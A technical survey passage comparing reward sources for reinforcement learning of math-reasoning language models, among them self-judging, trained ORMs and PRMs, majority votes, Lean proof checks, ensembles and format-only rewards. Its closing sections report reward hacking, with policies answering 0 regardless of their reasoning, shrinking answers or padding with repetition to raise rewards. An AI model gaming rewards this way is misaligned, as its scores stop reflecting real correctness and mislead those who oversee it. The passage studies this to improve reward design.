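Xiong and colleagues trained a policy to solve a problem, judge its solution and revise it if the verdict was "wrong". They built the training examples as follows:

1. The policy writes 50 solutions to each problem and eight evaluations of each solution. The researchers keep one evaluation whose verdict agrees with the answer key.
2. The policy revises its wrong solutions after a prompt tells it they are wrong. It also revises some correct solutions after the same message, which in this case is false.
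3. The researchers keep three kinds of sequence: a wrong solution, the verdict "wrong" and a correct revision; a correct solution, a mistaken verdict of "wrong" and a revision that is still correct; and a correct solution with the verdict "correct".

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 32,000 such sequences and then ran reinforcement learning with a reward for a correct final answer. Every stage of training used the answer key. The model judges itself without a key only at inference, so the experiment doesn't test whether a policy could learn from its own judgments.

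The resulting model got 75.8 percent of MATH-500 problems right on its first attempt and 80.2 percent after revision. A model trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, to answer only once got 79.4 percent. The revising model's lead was larger on two harder benchmarks, at 3.9 points on OlympiadBench and 5.3 on Minerva Math. When judging its own MATH-500 solutions, it accepted 98.6 percent of the correct ones but rejected only 47.6 percent of the wrong ones. Because it accepted nearly all its correct solutions, it changed a right answer to a wrong one on only 0.4 percent of problems.

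For a comparison with an external ORM, Xiong and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned on mathematics, and trained the ORM on the same kind of data as the self-judging model. The verdict here was a plain yes or no without reasoning. The results on MATH, in percent, were:

| Policy | Judge | First attempt | Final answer | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected |
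|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | External ORM | 36.2 | 39.2 | 66.9 | 88.4 |
| Original | Self-judging model | 36.2 | 38.9 | 67.0 | 86.7 |
| Self-judging model | Itself | 37.1 | 40.3 | 70.0 | 76.4 |
| Self-judging model | Answer key | 37.1 | 46.8 | 100 | 100 |

In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, the external ORM was a better judge than the self-rewarding model, with a false acceptance rate of 11.6 percent against 23.6 percent. By Lu and colleagues' formula, about 77 percent of the solutions the ORM accepted were correct, compared with 64 percent for the self-rewarding model. Xiong and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding outperforms correction with an external ORM because its final accuracy is 1.1 points higher, but 0.9 of those points come from better first attempts, which the judge does not affect.

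The two judges were almost equally accurate on the original policy's solutions, so most of the gap appeared only when the self-judging model judged its own solutions. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, because the training examples for judging came from the original policy and fine-tuning then changed how the model writes. The results would look the same if the model were lenient towards its own errors.

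The mix of training examples also affected how strict the judge was. When the mix contained about half as many correct first solutions, the self-judging model accepted 61.5 percent of its correct solutions and rejected 84.3 percent of its wrong ones. The ORM, trained on the same mix, did better on both measures. The self-judging model's final accuracy still rose slightly, to 40.8 percent, so in this set-up final accuracy is a poor guide to which model judges better.

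### Reading a verdict from one token

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, also train self-judging with an answer key, but their model doesn't have to write out an evaluation. They start from a known result about reinforcement learning with a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under this penalty satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

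where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant. In principle, one could therefore read off the reward from how much training has raised a solution's probability. In practice the ratio tends to grow in size with the solution's length, and $Z(x)$ is hard to compute.

Yang and colleagues avoid both problems by applying the formula to a single token $z_c$, which stands for "this solution is correct" and would come right after the solution. They pick a token that the model otherwise never uses. For their Qwen-based models its log-probability under the reference model is about −23 whatever the solution. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of 1 multiplies this tiny probability by $e^{10}$, which still adds only about $e^{-13}$ to the normalising constant. The constant is therefore almost exactly 1, its logarithm almost 0, and what remains is

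$$r(x,y) \approx 0.1\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(z_c \mid x,y) + 23\big]$$

During training, a squared-error loss pulls the right-hand side towards 1 for solutions that are correct according to the answer key and towards 0 for wrong ones. The model learns to give the token a log-probability of −13 after a correct solution and −23 after a wrong one. Even the higher value is a probability of about two in a million, so the token almost never appears in the text. At test time, a solution is accepted if its score is above 0.5, and computing the score takes one extra token.

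Yang and colleagues score each judge by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores 0. The table gives averages over three benchmarks for the smallest policy and five for the others. The column for prompted self-judging shows results for policies after ordinary gold-label training. In the other columns, all scorers judge solutions from the LaSeR-trained policy. One of these scorers is a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution separately.

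| Policy | Prompted self-judging | LaSeR | 7B PRM | 72B ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 51.0 | 72.5 | 69.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 | 79.6 | 77.4 | 80.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 38.8 | 77.6 | 75.9 | 76.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter policies judged their own solutions about as well as an ORM ten times their size. Self-judging did much worse in Xiong and colleagues' study, and the difference may come from the training data. LaSeR labels the policy's newest solutions throughout training, so the judge keeps learning from the current policy's work. The external scorers learned from other models' solutions, which puts them at a disadvantage here. An ORM trained on the same fresh labels might do just as well, but Yang and colleagues did not include one.

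Label quality also matters. When Yang and colleagues moved from mathematics to general reasoning and used labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter checking model, the same measure reached only 65 to 70 percent during training. They suspect that noisy labels and the policy's weaker reasoning outside mathematics both lowered the figure.

### Trained scorers against the majority vote

The best evidence for trained scorers comes from the Qwen team's study of process reward models (PRMs). Zhang and colleagues compared their own PRMs with nine other PRMs and with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an earlier 72-billion-parameter ORM from the same company. Every model chose from the same samples used for the majority vote. The first two rows show averages over seven benchmarks, and the row with 64 samples shows an average over six, including AIME 2024.

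| Policy | Samples | Majority vote | 72B ORM | 72B PRM | 7B PRM | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 67.6 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 8 | 70.2 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 64 | 56.3 | 60.5 | 59.2 | 56.1 | 76.3 |

With the 7-billion-parameter policy and eight samples, the ORM gained 2.7 points over the vote, about a third of what a perfect scorer would have gained. The nine other PRMs, including some of the best-known open ones, all did worse than the vote, averaging between 61.6 and 64.9 percent.

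Model size explains part of the ORM's success. Its lead over the vote shrank to 0.6 points when the policy was as large as the scorer, and the 7-billion-parameter PRM did worse than the vote when it chose among the larger policy's solutions. A comparison between self-rewarding and a much larger ORM therefore partly reflects their difference in size.

The ORM's 4.2-point lead over the vote with 64 samples also depends heavily on AIME, where the ORM picked the right answer to 11 of the 30 problems and the vote to 5. Across the other five benchmarks, the lead is only about one point, and on MATH-500 the vote was ahead, 84.2 percent to 82.0. One would expect a scorer to help on AIME, because the most common answer to a very hard problem is often wrong.

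Some methods combine votes and scores. Yang and colleagues weighted each vote by LaSeR's score, which improved on the plain vote on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) repeats best-of-$N$ on random resamples of the solutions and returns the most frequent winner. With 128 samples and two general-purpose reward models, it beat plain best-of-$N$ in every setting. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) discards answers that occur too rarely and ranks the rest by their average reward. Both methods guard against choosing an answer because of a single overrated solution, which can happen with best-of-$N$.

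A scorer can do well at best-of-$N$ and still be poor at finding mistakes in reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also tested the scorers on ProcessBench, where the task is to locate the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The 72-billion-parameter ORM scored 38.9 out of 100 and the PRM of the same size scored 78.3, although the two were almost equally good at choosing answers. Even some PRMs seem to base their scores mainly on the answer. For four of the open PRMs, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40 percent of solutions.

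### Correctness or surface consistency

A scorer could also do well by recognising what correct solutions tend to look like. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by changing the scorer's input. A 1-billion-parameter Llama policy averaged 24.8 percent on four benchmarks without selection. An 8-billion-parameter ORM trained on correctness labels raised this to 35.2 percent by choosing among eight solutions. When Xu and colleagues gave the ORM the solutions without the problem statement, the average was still 32.2 percent, so about 70 percent of the gain remained.

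They conclude that reward models check whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the question. But when they paired the solutions with the wrong problem, accuracy fell to 24.0 percent, slightly below the level without selection. Replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones also changed a PRM's scores more than deleting the problem did. The scorers evidently do use the question when there is one. Deleting it removes less information than it seems to, because a written solution usually repeats the important facts of the problem. Without the question, though, a scorer can't detect when a coherent solution is based on a misreading of the problem.

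The choice of wrong solutions can also make a scorer look better than it is. *AceMath* (2024) compares two benchmarks built on MATH-500. RewardBench pairs one correct solution written by a person with one wrong solution written by GPT-4, and accuracies exceed 95 percent. RewardMATH, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2024, has one correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, and nine wrong ones from various models. Most reward models pick the correct one about 30 percent of the time or less, compared with 10 percent for random guessing.

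Part of the drop comes from having more candidates. If a scorer ranks the correct solution above any given wrong one 95 percent of the time, and the nine comparisons are independent, it ranks the correct solution first in $0.95^9$, or about 63 percent, of cases. That is twice what most models achieved. The rest of the drop is probably due to differences in style. The human solutions are shorter and less detailed than the machine-written ones, so a scorer can distinguish them without checking any mathematics.

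## Which score trains the better model

When a score only selects among finished solutions, each mistake affects one answer, but in training a mistake also changes the policy that writes the next solutions to be scored. A scorer that selects well may therefore be a poor source of rewards. Several research groups have tested this by training the same starting policy on the same problems with different sources of reward.

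### Pairs from votes and pairs from a reward model

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, compared majority votes with a trained reward model. Their method, ScPO, turns votes into preference pairs:

1. The policy writes $k$ solutions to each problem, usually eight. The vote count $V(y)$ is the number of solutions with the same final answer as $y$.
2. A solution with the most common answer becomes the chosen response $y^+$, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response $y^-$.
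3. The pair is kept only if the chosen answer has at least half the votes. In the second round on GSM8K and MATH, the threshold rises to 70 and 60 percent.
4. The policy trains on the pairs, and the new policy starts the next round.

A model also writes extra problems without answers, and these go through the same filter. Each pair has a weight equal to its margin of votes:

$$w = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

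The loss combines direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model, with a term that makes the chosen solution more probable:

$$\mathcal{L} = -w\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^- \mid x)}\right) + \frac{1}{|y^+|}\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\right]$$

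Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round and $\beta$ is 0.5. In the earlier example of ten samples, with five answers of 18, four of 12 (the correct answer) and one of 7, ScPO would pair an 18 with the 7 at a weight of 0.4. Both answers are wrong, and the correct solutions would not be used.

For the comparison, Prasad and colleagues had ArmoRM, a public 8-billion-parameter reward model for human preferences, rate the solutions, then paired the highest-rated with the lowest-rated and gave each pair a weight of 1. A third set of pairs used the answer key to match a correct solution with an incorrect one. The policies were 8-billion-parameter Llama models. The third problem set was ZebraLogic, which has 1,000 logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid from clues. The table shows accuracy in percent after one and two rounds, with one answer per problem.

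| Policy and problems | Before | ArmoRM pairs | Vote pairs | Answer-key pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 41.2 | 48.7, 50.1 | 61.0, 63.9 | 61.4, 64.3 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 14.5 | 18.1, 18.1 | 17.4, 19.7 | 18.6, 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 43.1 | 58.6, 60.0 | 61.6, 64.2 | 60.1, 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 15.7 | 20.7, 20.7 | 19.4, 23.2 | 22.4, 22.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, ZebraLogic | 11.6 | 11.3, not run | 17.0, 18.1 | no key available |

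After two rounds, vote pairs were ahead of ArmoRM pairs in every comparison and close to answer-key pairs. Their lead over ArmoRM pairs on GSM8K was 13.8 points with Llama 3 as the policy, but 4.2 with Llama 3.1. After one round, ArmoRM pairs were ahead on MATH with both policies.

The lead of vote pairs over ArmoRM pairs also shrinks when the trained policies vote among eight samples at test time. After one round on GSM8K, Llama 3 reached 71.5 percent with vote pairs and 70.0 percent with ArmoRM pairs, while Llama 3.1 did slightly better with ArmoRM pairs. Training on votes seems mainly to make a policy give its majority answer on the first attempt. After the second round, however, vote pairs were also ahead with test-time voting.

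The two sets of pairs differed in weighting and filtering as well as in scorer. The weights matter little on GSM8K, where training on unweighted vote pairs still brought Llama 3 to 58.5 percent after one round. The filter matters more on MATH. Prasad and colleagues also ran ScPO there with a threshold so low that it excluded nothing. Chosen solutions were then correct only 18 percentage points more often than rejected ones, and the policy reached 15.4 percent, against 18.1 percent for ArmoRM on a similar number of pairs. With the usual threshold, the margin was 57 points and the policy reached 17.4 percent with about a quarter as many pairs. On MATH, votes therefore did worse than the reward model when both were used to label every problem, and much of their value came from identifying which problems to skip. The gap between ArmoRM's highest and lowest ratings could also have been used as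 a filter, but the ArmoRM pairs were not filtered.

### Does distribution shift explain the result?

ArmoRM's training data included the training problems of GSM8K and MATH, which were also used to produce its pairs here, but did not include ZebraLogic. If reward models lose because the problems are unfamiliar, ArmoRM should have done well on GSM8K and MATH and badly on ZebraLogic.

The results for ZebraLogic and MATH fit this explanation. On ZebraLogic, one round of training on ArmoRM pairs didn't increase the share of puzzles completed, while vote pairs raised it by 5.4 points. The GSM8K results don't fit, because those problems were familiar to ArmoRM, yet the vote's lead with Llama 3 after one round was 12.4 points, more than twice its lead on the unfamiliar puzzles. ArmoRM also ranked a wrong solution above a correct one more often than the vote did on all three sets. Unfamiliar problems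 may have made ArmoRM worse, but they can't be the whole explanation. The solutions may also have been unlike those in its training data, but this experiment doesn't test that.

The reliability of the vote is at least as good an explanation. Prasad and colleagues measured how well vote counts ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, using Somers' $D$, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for no association. It was 0.92 on ZebraLogic, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH. An answer to a ZebraLogic puzzle is a whole table, so two wrong solutions will rarely agree by chance. The vote was least reliable on MATH, where ArmoRM came out ahead after one round. Because there were only three sets of problems, and ZebraLogic had a different policy and more vote pairs, the experiment can't separate the effect of a strong vote from that of a weak reward model.

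### Votes propose, proofs decide

An agreement reward reinforces whatever answer is most common. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The model being trained writes eight solutions to a problem, and three other models, each with 32 billion parameters, process the most common answer. The first translates the problem and the answer into a formal statement, the second checks that the translation is faithful, and the third tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

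Lean rules out false proofs, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. On the training problems, the whole pipeline accepted 88.0 percent of the correct answers it received, and 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. A prompted 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 96.1 percent of the correct answers, but only 75.9 percent of the answers it accepted were correct.

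Even an imperfect check removes many false rewards. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B's majority answer was correct for 50.9 percent of problems, so majority voting alone would have rewarded a wrong answer on 49.1 percent. The pipeline accepted the majority answer for 53.0 percent of problems. If 15.5 percent of those answers were wrong, it rewarded a wrong majority answer on about 8 percent of all problems.

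Chen and colleagues trained three policies with GRPO on 7,500 MATH problems, changing only the reward. Self-certainty and entropy are confidence rewards, computed here from the tokens of the final answer. The external judge is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In another run, the same model answered each problem, and its answers served as the answer key. The table shows average accuracy in percent over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500, GSM8K and AMC, another American competition.

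| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.2 | 27.6 | 29.7 |
| Majority vote | 34.9 | 31.4 | 43.1 |
| Self-certainty | 33.0 | 27.4 | 44.0 |
| Entropy | 37.3 | 26.0 | 44.2 |
| External judge, 72B | 37.3 | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| Answers written by the 72B model | 39.1 | 33.2 | 45.6 |
| Proof-checked vote | 39.1 | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| Gold labels | 38.7 | 32.0 | 48.4 |

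The proof-checked vote did better than the other votes, the confidence rewards and the judge for all three policies, and about as well as gold-label training. But for the two smaller policies, answers from a larger model worked just as well without proofs. The comparison with gold labels is uncertain for Qwen2.5-7B, because gold labels are 1.5 points ahead in the individual benchmark results but 1.5 points behind in a summary elsewhere in the paper.

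### When Lean finds no proof

At the start of training, Lean found no proof for 47 percent of the majority answers. Those answers may have been wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed. If every solution to these problems received a reward of 0, GRPO would provide no training signal. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback, ResZero, which mildly penalises the majority answer and ranks the remaining solutions by how often their answers occur.

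Let $v$ be the majority's share of the votes, and let $z_i$ be the share of the *other* minority solutions that agree with solution $i$. With $\bar z$ as the average of $z_i$ over the minority and $c = 0.01$, the rewards are

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -cv + cv^2 & \text{for the majority answer} \\ v\,(z_i - \bar z) + cv^2 & \text{for any other answer} \end{cases}$$

In the ten-sample example, the majority answer of 18 has $v = 0.5$. Each solution that answers 12 agrees with three of the other four minority solutions, so its $z_i$ is 0.75, while the single 7 has $z_i = 0$. The rewards are $-0.0025$ for each 18, $+0.0775$ for each 12 and $-0.2975$ for the 7, and they sum to zero over the group. The GRPO advantages are about $-0.02$, $+0.73$ and $-2.80$. The correct answer, 12, gains probability, whereas a plain vote would give it an advantage of $-1$. The penalty on the majority is tiny, and the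 main effect is to favour the runner-up.

ResZero can reward a correct solution only if a minority answer is correct. When the majority answer of Qwen2.5-7B was wrong, 78 to 85 percent of the groups contained no correct solution, so in those groups ResZero could only favour one wrong answer over another. Accuracy averaged over the three policies and five mathematics benchmarks was still higher with ResZero (39.6 percent) than with a reward of zero (37.6 percent) or rewards for a randomly chosen answer (32.9 percent). The fallback was used less often as training went on, because the share of majority answers with a proof rose from 53.0 to 70.7 percent.

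A lead of one or two points between single runs is weak evidence in these results, because two rewards that should be equivalent produced very different scores. Another fallback rewards the majority answer even when no proof is found. By the paper's formula, this is the same reward as a plain vote, yet Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.3 percent with the fallback and 43.1 percent with the plain vote. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to reinforcing unproved answers, but a plain vote reinforces them too. One run may have collapsed, as long runs on agreement rewards can, or the implementations may have differed.

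Proof checking is also slow. A training step took about 100 seconds with gold labels, and Lean initially added about 200 seconds to that, compared with 80 for the external judge. Storing earlier verdicts shortens this delay later in training, when many answers recur.

### Several policies instead of one

Most mathematical problems have no ready formal statement, and a cheaper way to correct a policy's vote is to bring in other policies. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, first measure what goes wrong with a single one. Let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $r_i^*$ the reward from the answer key and $\tilde r_i$ the reward the policy would give on the basis of its own samples alone. For a group of $G$ solutions, their measures of reward noise and of coupling between policy and reward are

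$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad \rho_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

A third measure compares the total under-reward of correct solutions, FN, with the total over-reward of wrong ones, FP. If $p$ is the share of correct solutions, then

$$\rho_{\text{sym}} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FP}} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is zero when errors are equally likely on correct and wrong solutions, and negative when over-reward dominates. In the ten-sample example, the majority vote has a noise of 0.9 because nine of the ten rewards are wrong, and a coupling of 1 because the policy's own samples completely determine the reward. Rewarding each solution with its answer's share of the votes would reduce the noise to 0.5.

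To find out which errors matter most, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a majority-vote reward on newly generated arithmetic problems and used the answer key to correct some of the rewards. Without corrections, final accuracy was 57.6 percent. Correcting 10, 30, 50 and 100 percent of the over-rewards raised it to 66.6, 75.4, 83.1 and 96.0 percent. Correcting every under-reward raised it to only 74.8 percent. Over-reward also did more damage in a separate experiment that held the amount of noise constant, which suggests that the difference isn't only due to over-rewards possibly being more numerous.

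Their remedy, RLER, trains two copies of the same base model on different halves of the problems. Each copy writes eight solutions, and the 16 solutions share one vote. The reward for a solution with answer $a_i$ is

$$r_i = (1-\lambda)\,\bar p(a_i) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat a]$$

where $\bar p(a_i)$ is the answer's share of the pooled votes, $\hat a$ is the majority answer and $\lambda$ is the pair's combined confidence in it. When the copies disagree, $\lambda$ is low, so the minority answers keep more credit and fewer majority solutions enter the update. After training, the copies' weights are merged into one model.

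With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RLER averaged 37.5 percent on six competition benchmarks, compared with 33.0 for a plain majority vote, 35.3 for the best other self-rewarding method and 38.9 for gold-label training. The paper's figures of 6.2 percent above the best self-rewarding baseline and 3.6 percent below gold labels are relative differences, equal to 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. Training with a judge-based reward, which the paper classes as self-rewarding, reduced accuracy from 25.7 percent to 13.4.

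The gap to gold labels was much wider on the new arithmetic problems, which cannot have been in any model's earlier training data. On these problems, four copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 71.5 percent, compared with 57.4 percent for a plain vote and 93.2 percent for gold labels. Pooling the votes accounts for most of the improvement, since an ensemble with an ordinary majority reward reached 67.6 percent. But the copies start from the same model, and pooling can't remove errors they share.

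*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) changes the source of the vote in two other ways. One version has an external model paraphrase each problem and uses the majority answer to each wording as the label for the other wording. The other version takes votes from a teacher model whose weights are a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights. After training on about 14,000 problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 61.3 percent on four mathematics benchmarks with the teacher version, compared with 57.9 with the plain vote and 65.0 with gold labels. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the paraphrase version scored 3.0 and 0.9 points above the plain vote with the Qwen policies and 0.5 points below it with Llama.

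Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the teacher version outperformed gold-label training on GSM8K, 94.0 percent to 87.2 percent. It trailed by 6 to 8 points on the three harder benchmarks. Before training, the same policy had solved 72.4 percent of MATH-500 but only 27.8 percent of the much easier GSM8K. It almost certainly could already do the arithmetic for grade-school problems, so much of the gain on GSM8K probably came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read.

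### Rewards that never look at the answer

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how far rewarding format alone can raise accuracy. Their reward is 1 if a program can read the final answer as mathematics and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer is correct. During the first 15 steps of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose about as fast with this reward as with gold labels, and these steps produced about 85 percent of the total improvement. After that, accuracy in the format-only run levelled off.

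A second version adds a reward for length. If $x$ is the solution's length as a fraction of the maximum, the reward is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 - (1 - 2x)^2 & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 1 - 2(2x - 1)^2 & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The length reward rises from 0 for an empty solution to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to $-1$ at the maximum. A badly formatted solution can't get a positive total reward. The table shows average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023 for models trained on a shared set of problems.

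| Policy | Before | Format only | Format and length | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |

Rewarding format alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, compared with 16.4 points for gold labels. For the Llama and Mistral policies, it achieved 59 and 44 percent of the gold-label gain, respectively. Rewarding format and length together did better than gold labels on three of the six policies, but these leads are small or come from only a few problems. More than half of the 3.8-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from solving two more AIME problems.

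Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly activates abilities the base model already has. That may not hold generally, but their control shows that a gain over the untrained policy is not enough to show that a reward carries information about correctness, because a reward with no access to the answer can produce a similar gain. A fairer baseline is the same policy after training on format.

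None of the other four studies compares its rewards with that baseline, but the *JURY-RL* results show why it matters. With Qwen2.5-7B, majority vote, self-certainty, entropy and the external judge all raised average accuracy by 13 to 15 points and finished within about one point of one another. If scoring accuracy were the main cause, rewards this different would probably not produce such similar gains. Improved presentation more likely explains most of the gain. The new arithmetic problems are a stricter test. On these, Tan and colleagues found that random rewards did not improve the policy and that gold labels had a large advantage.

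### The comparisons and their scorers

None of the five studies trains a policy on scores from a strict ORM, one trained on correctness labels. The closest is ArmoRM, a preference reward model whose training data included mathematics. The 72-billion-parameter judge in *JURY-RL* is separate from the policy, but it is a prompted general model. These experiments therefore support agreement rewards over one preference reward model and one prompted judge. They do not test training with a strong ORM, such as the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that beat the majority vote at choosing among finished solutions.

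| Study | Design | Scorers compared | Base models | Result | Strict ORM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Two rounds of training on preference pairs | Votes, ArmoRM, answer key | Llama 3 and 3.1, 8B | Votes lead ArmoRM by 1.6 to 13.8 points on GSM8K and MATH, and end close to the answer key | No; preference reward model |
| Chen and colleagues | GRPO on MATH | Vote, confidence, 72B judge, proof-checked vote, gold labels | Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B | Proof-checked vote leads the plain vote by 1.4 to 4.2 points | No; prompted judge |
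| Tan and colleagues | GRPO with pooled votes | Single-policy rewards, ensemble, gold labels | Mainly Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ensemble is 1.4 points below gold labels on competitions and 21.7 below on new arithmetic | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | GRPO with votes from paraphrases or a teacher | Vote, confidence, Co-rewarding, gold labels | Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, 1.7B to 8B | Teacher version leads the plain vote by 3.4 points with Qwen3-8B | No |
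| Xin and colleagues | GRPO with rewards that ignore the answer | Format, format and length, gold labels | Six models, 1.5B to 72B | Format alone gives 44 to 101 percent of the gain from gold labels | No |

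## What happens when training on each score continues

Most of these comparisons report accuracy after a fixed, fairly short period of training, which can end before a reward starts to damage the policy. He et al. kept training on self-generated rewards well beyond the early gains. In nearly every setting they tried, accuracy rose at first and then fell.

### From agreement to a single answer

The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. At each step the policy wrote eight solutions to each of 64 problems, and GRPO rewarded those that matched the majority answer. Early on, accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 was at least as high as in a run with gold labels. Then accuracy fell while the average reward continued to rise. The rewards also agreed less and less often with those that gold labels would have given.

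Tuning delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With the most stable settings, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. Sampling more solutions per problem made training less stable, even though it makes the vote more reliable. With 32 solutions per problem, the policy collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it lasted a full pass through the data. He et al. suggest that a larger sample strengthens the signal in favour of the majority answer, so the policy converges on that answer sooner.

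*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rise and fall with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75 percent of the final accuracy of a run with gold labels. As accuracy dropped, the reward jumped, and so did the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. By the end, the policy responded to nearly every problem with almost random tokens followed by the same final answer.

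Under the agreement reward, a policy that answers 0 to every problem earns the full reward, because every sample matches the majority. A policy that tries to solve the problems earns less. If 60 percent of its samples give the majority answer on average, its average reward is 0.6, even if all the majority answers are correct. Once all the samples agree, every GRPO advantage is zero, and nothing pushes the policy back towards correct answers. Under a convergence theorem by He and colleagues, the policy settles on its initial majority answer for each problem, which would not by itself lead to one answer for all of them.

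The agreement reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning need not deteriorate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes two solutions that Qwen2.5-3B wrote after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In the first, about preparing a sucrose solution, the reasoning correctly arrives at 68.4 grams of sucrose, but the final answer is 0. In the second, about the maximum speed of a wheel, the reasoning derives the correct formula, but the final answer is also 0. All the samples for both questions ended in 0, so they received the full reward. In these two cases the policy could still solve the problem, but it had learned to answer 0 regardless of the result.

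### Confidence rewards fail differently

He and colleagues compared the majority vote with four confidence rewards, tuning the settings for each separately.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The same final answer as most samples | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
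| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability | Repetition |

Solutions get shorter because the reward is the product of the token probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token solution has a probability of about 0.005 and a 10-token solution about 0.35, so cutting 40 tokens of reasoning raises the reward almost seventyfold.

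Averaging removes the advantage of short answers but rewards padding. The same 50 tokens have an average log-probability of −0.105. If the policy then repeats a phrase for another 150 tokens, each with a probability of 0.999, the average rises to −0.027. He and colleagues suggest that using an average log-probability would probably make the probability reward less biased towards short answers. But their trajectory-level entropy reward uses the same formula, and training on it ended in repetition, so the change might only replace the bias towards short answers with repetition.

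Self-certainty was among the more stable rewards in this comparison, although its gains were small. But Rahman and colleagues found that it collapsed in every setting they tried. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, it collapsed after only about 200 steps. They used different policies and tuned each reward less extensively, so its apparent stability may depend on the model and the settings.

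### Small sets of problems

Whether training collapses also depends on the number of training problems. He et al. drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and trained on each set for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Runs with 128 problems or fewer stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward hacking. In three repetitions with different random seeds, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did. Reusing problems can't be the cause of the collapse, because each problem was used 600 times in the smallest set and only about 37 times in the set of 512.

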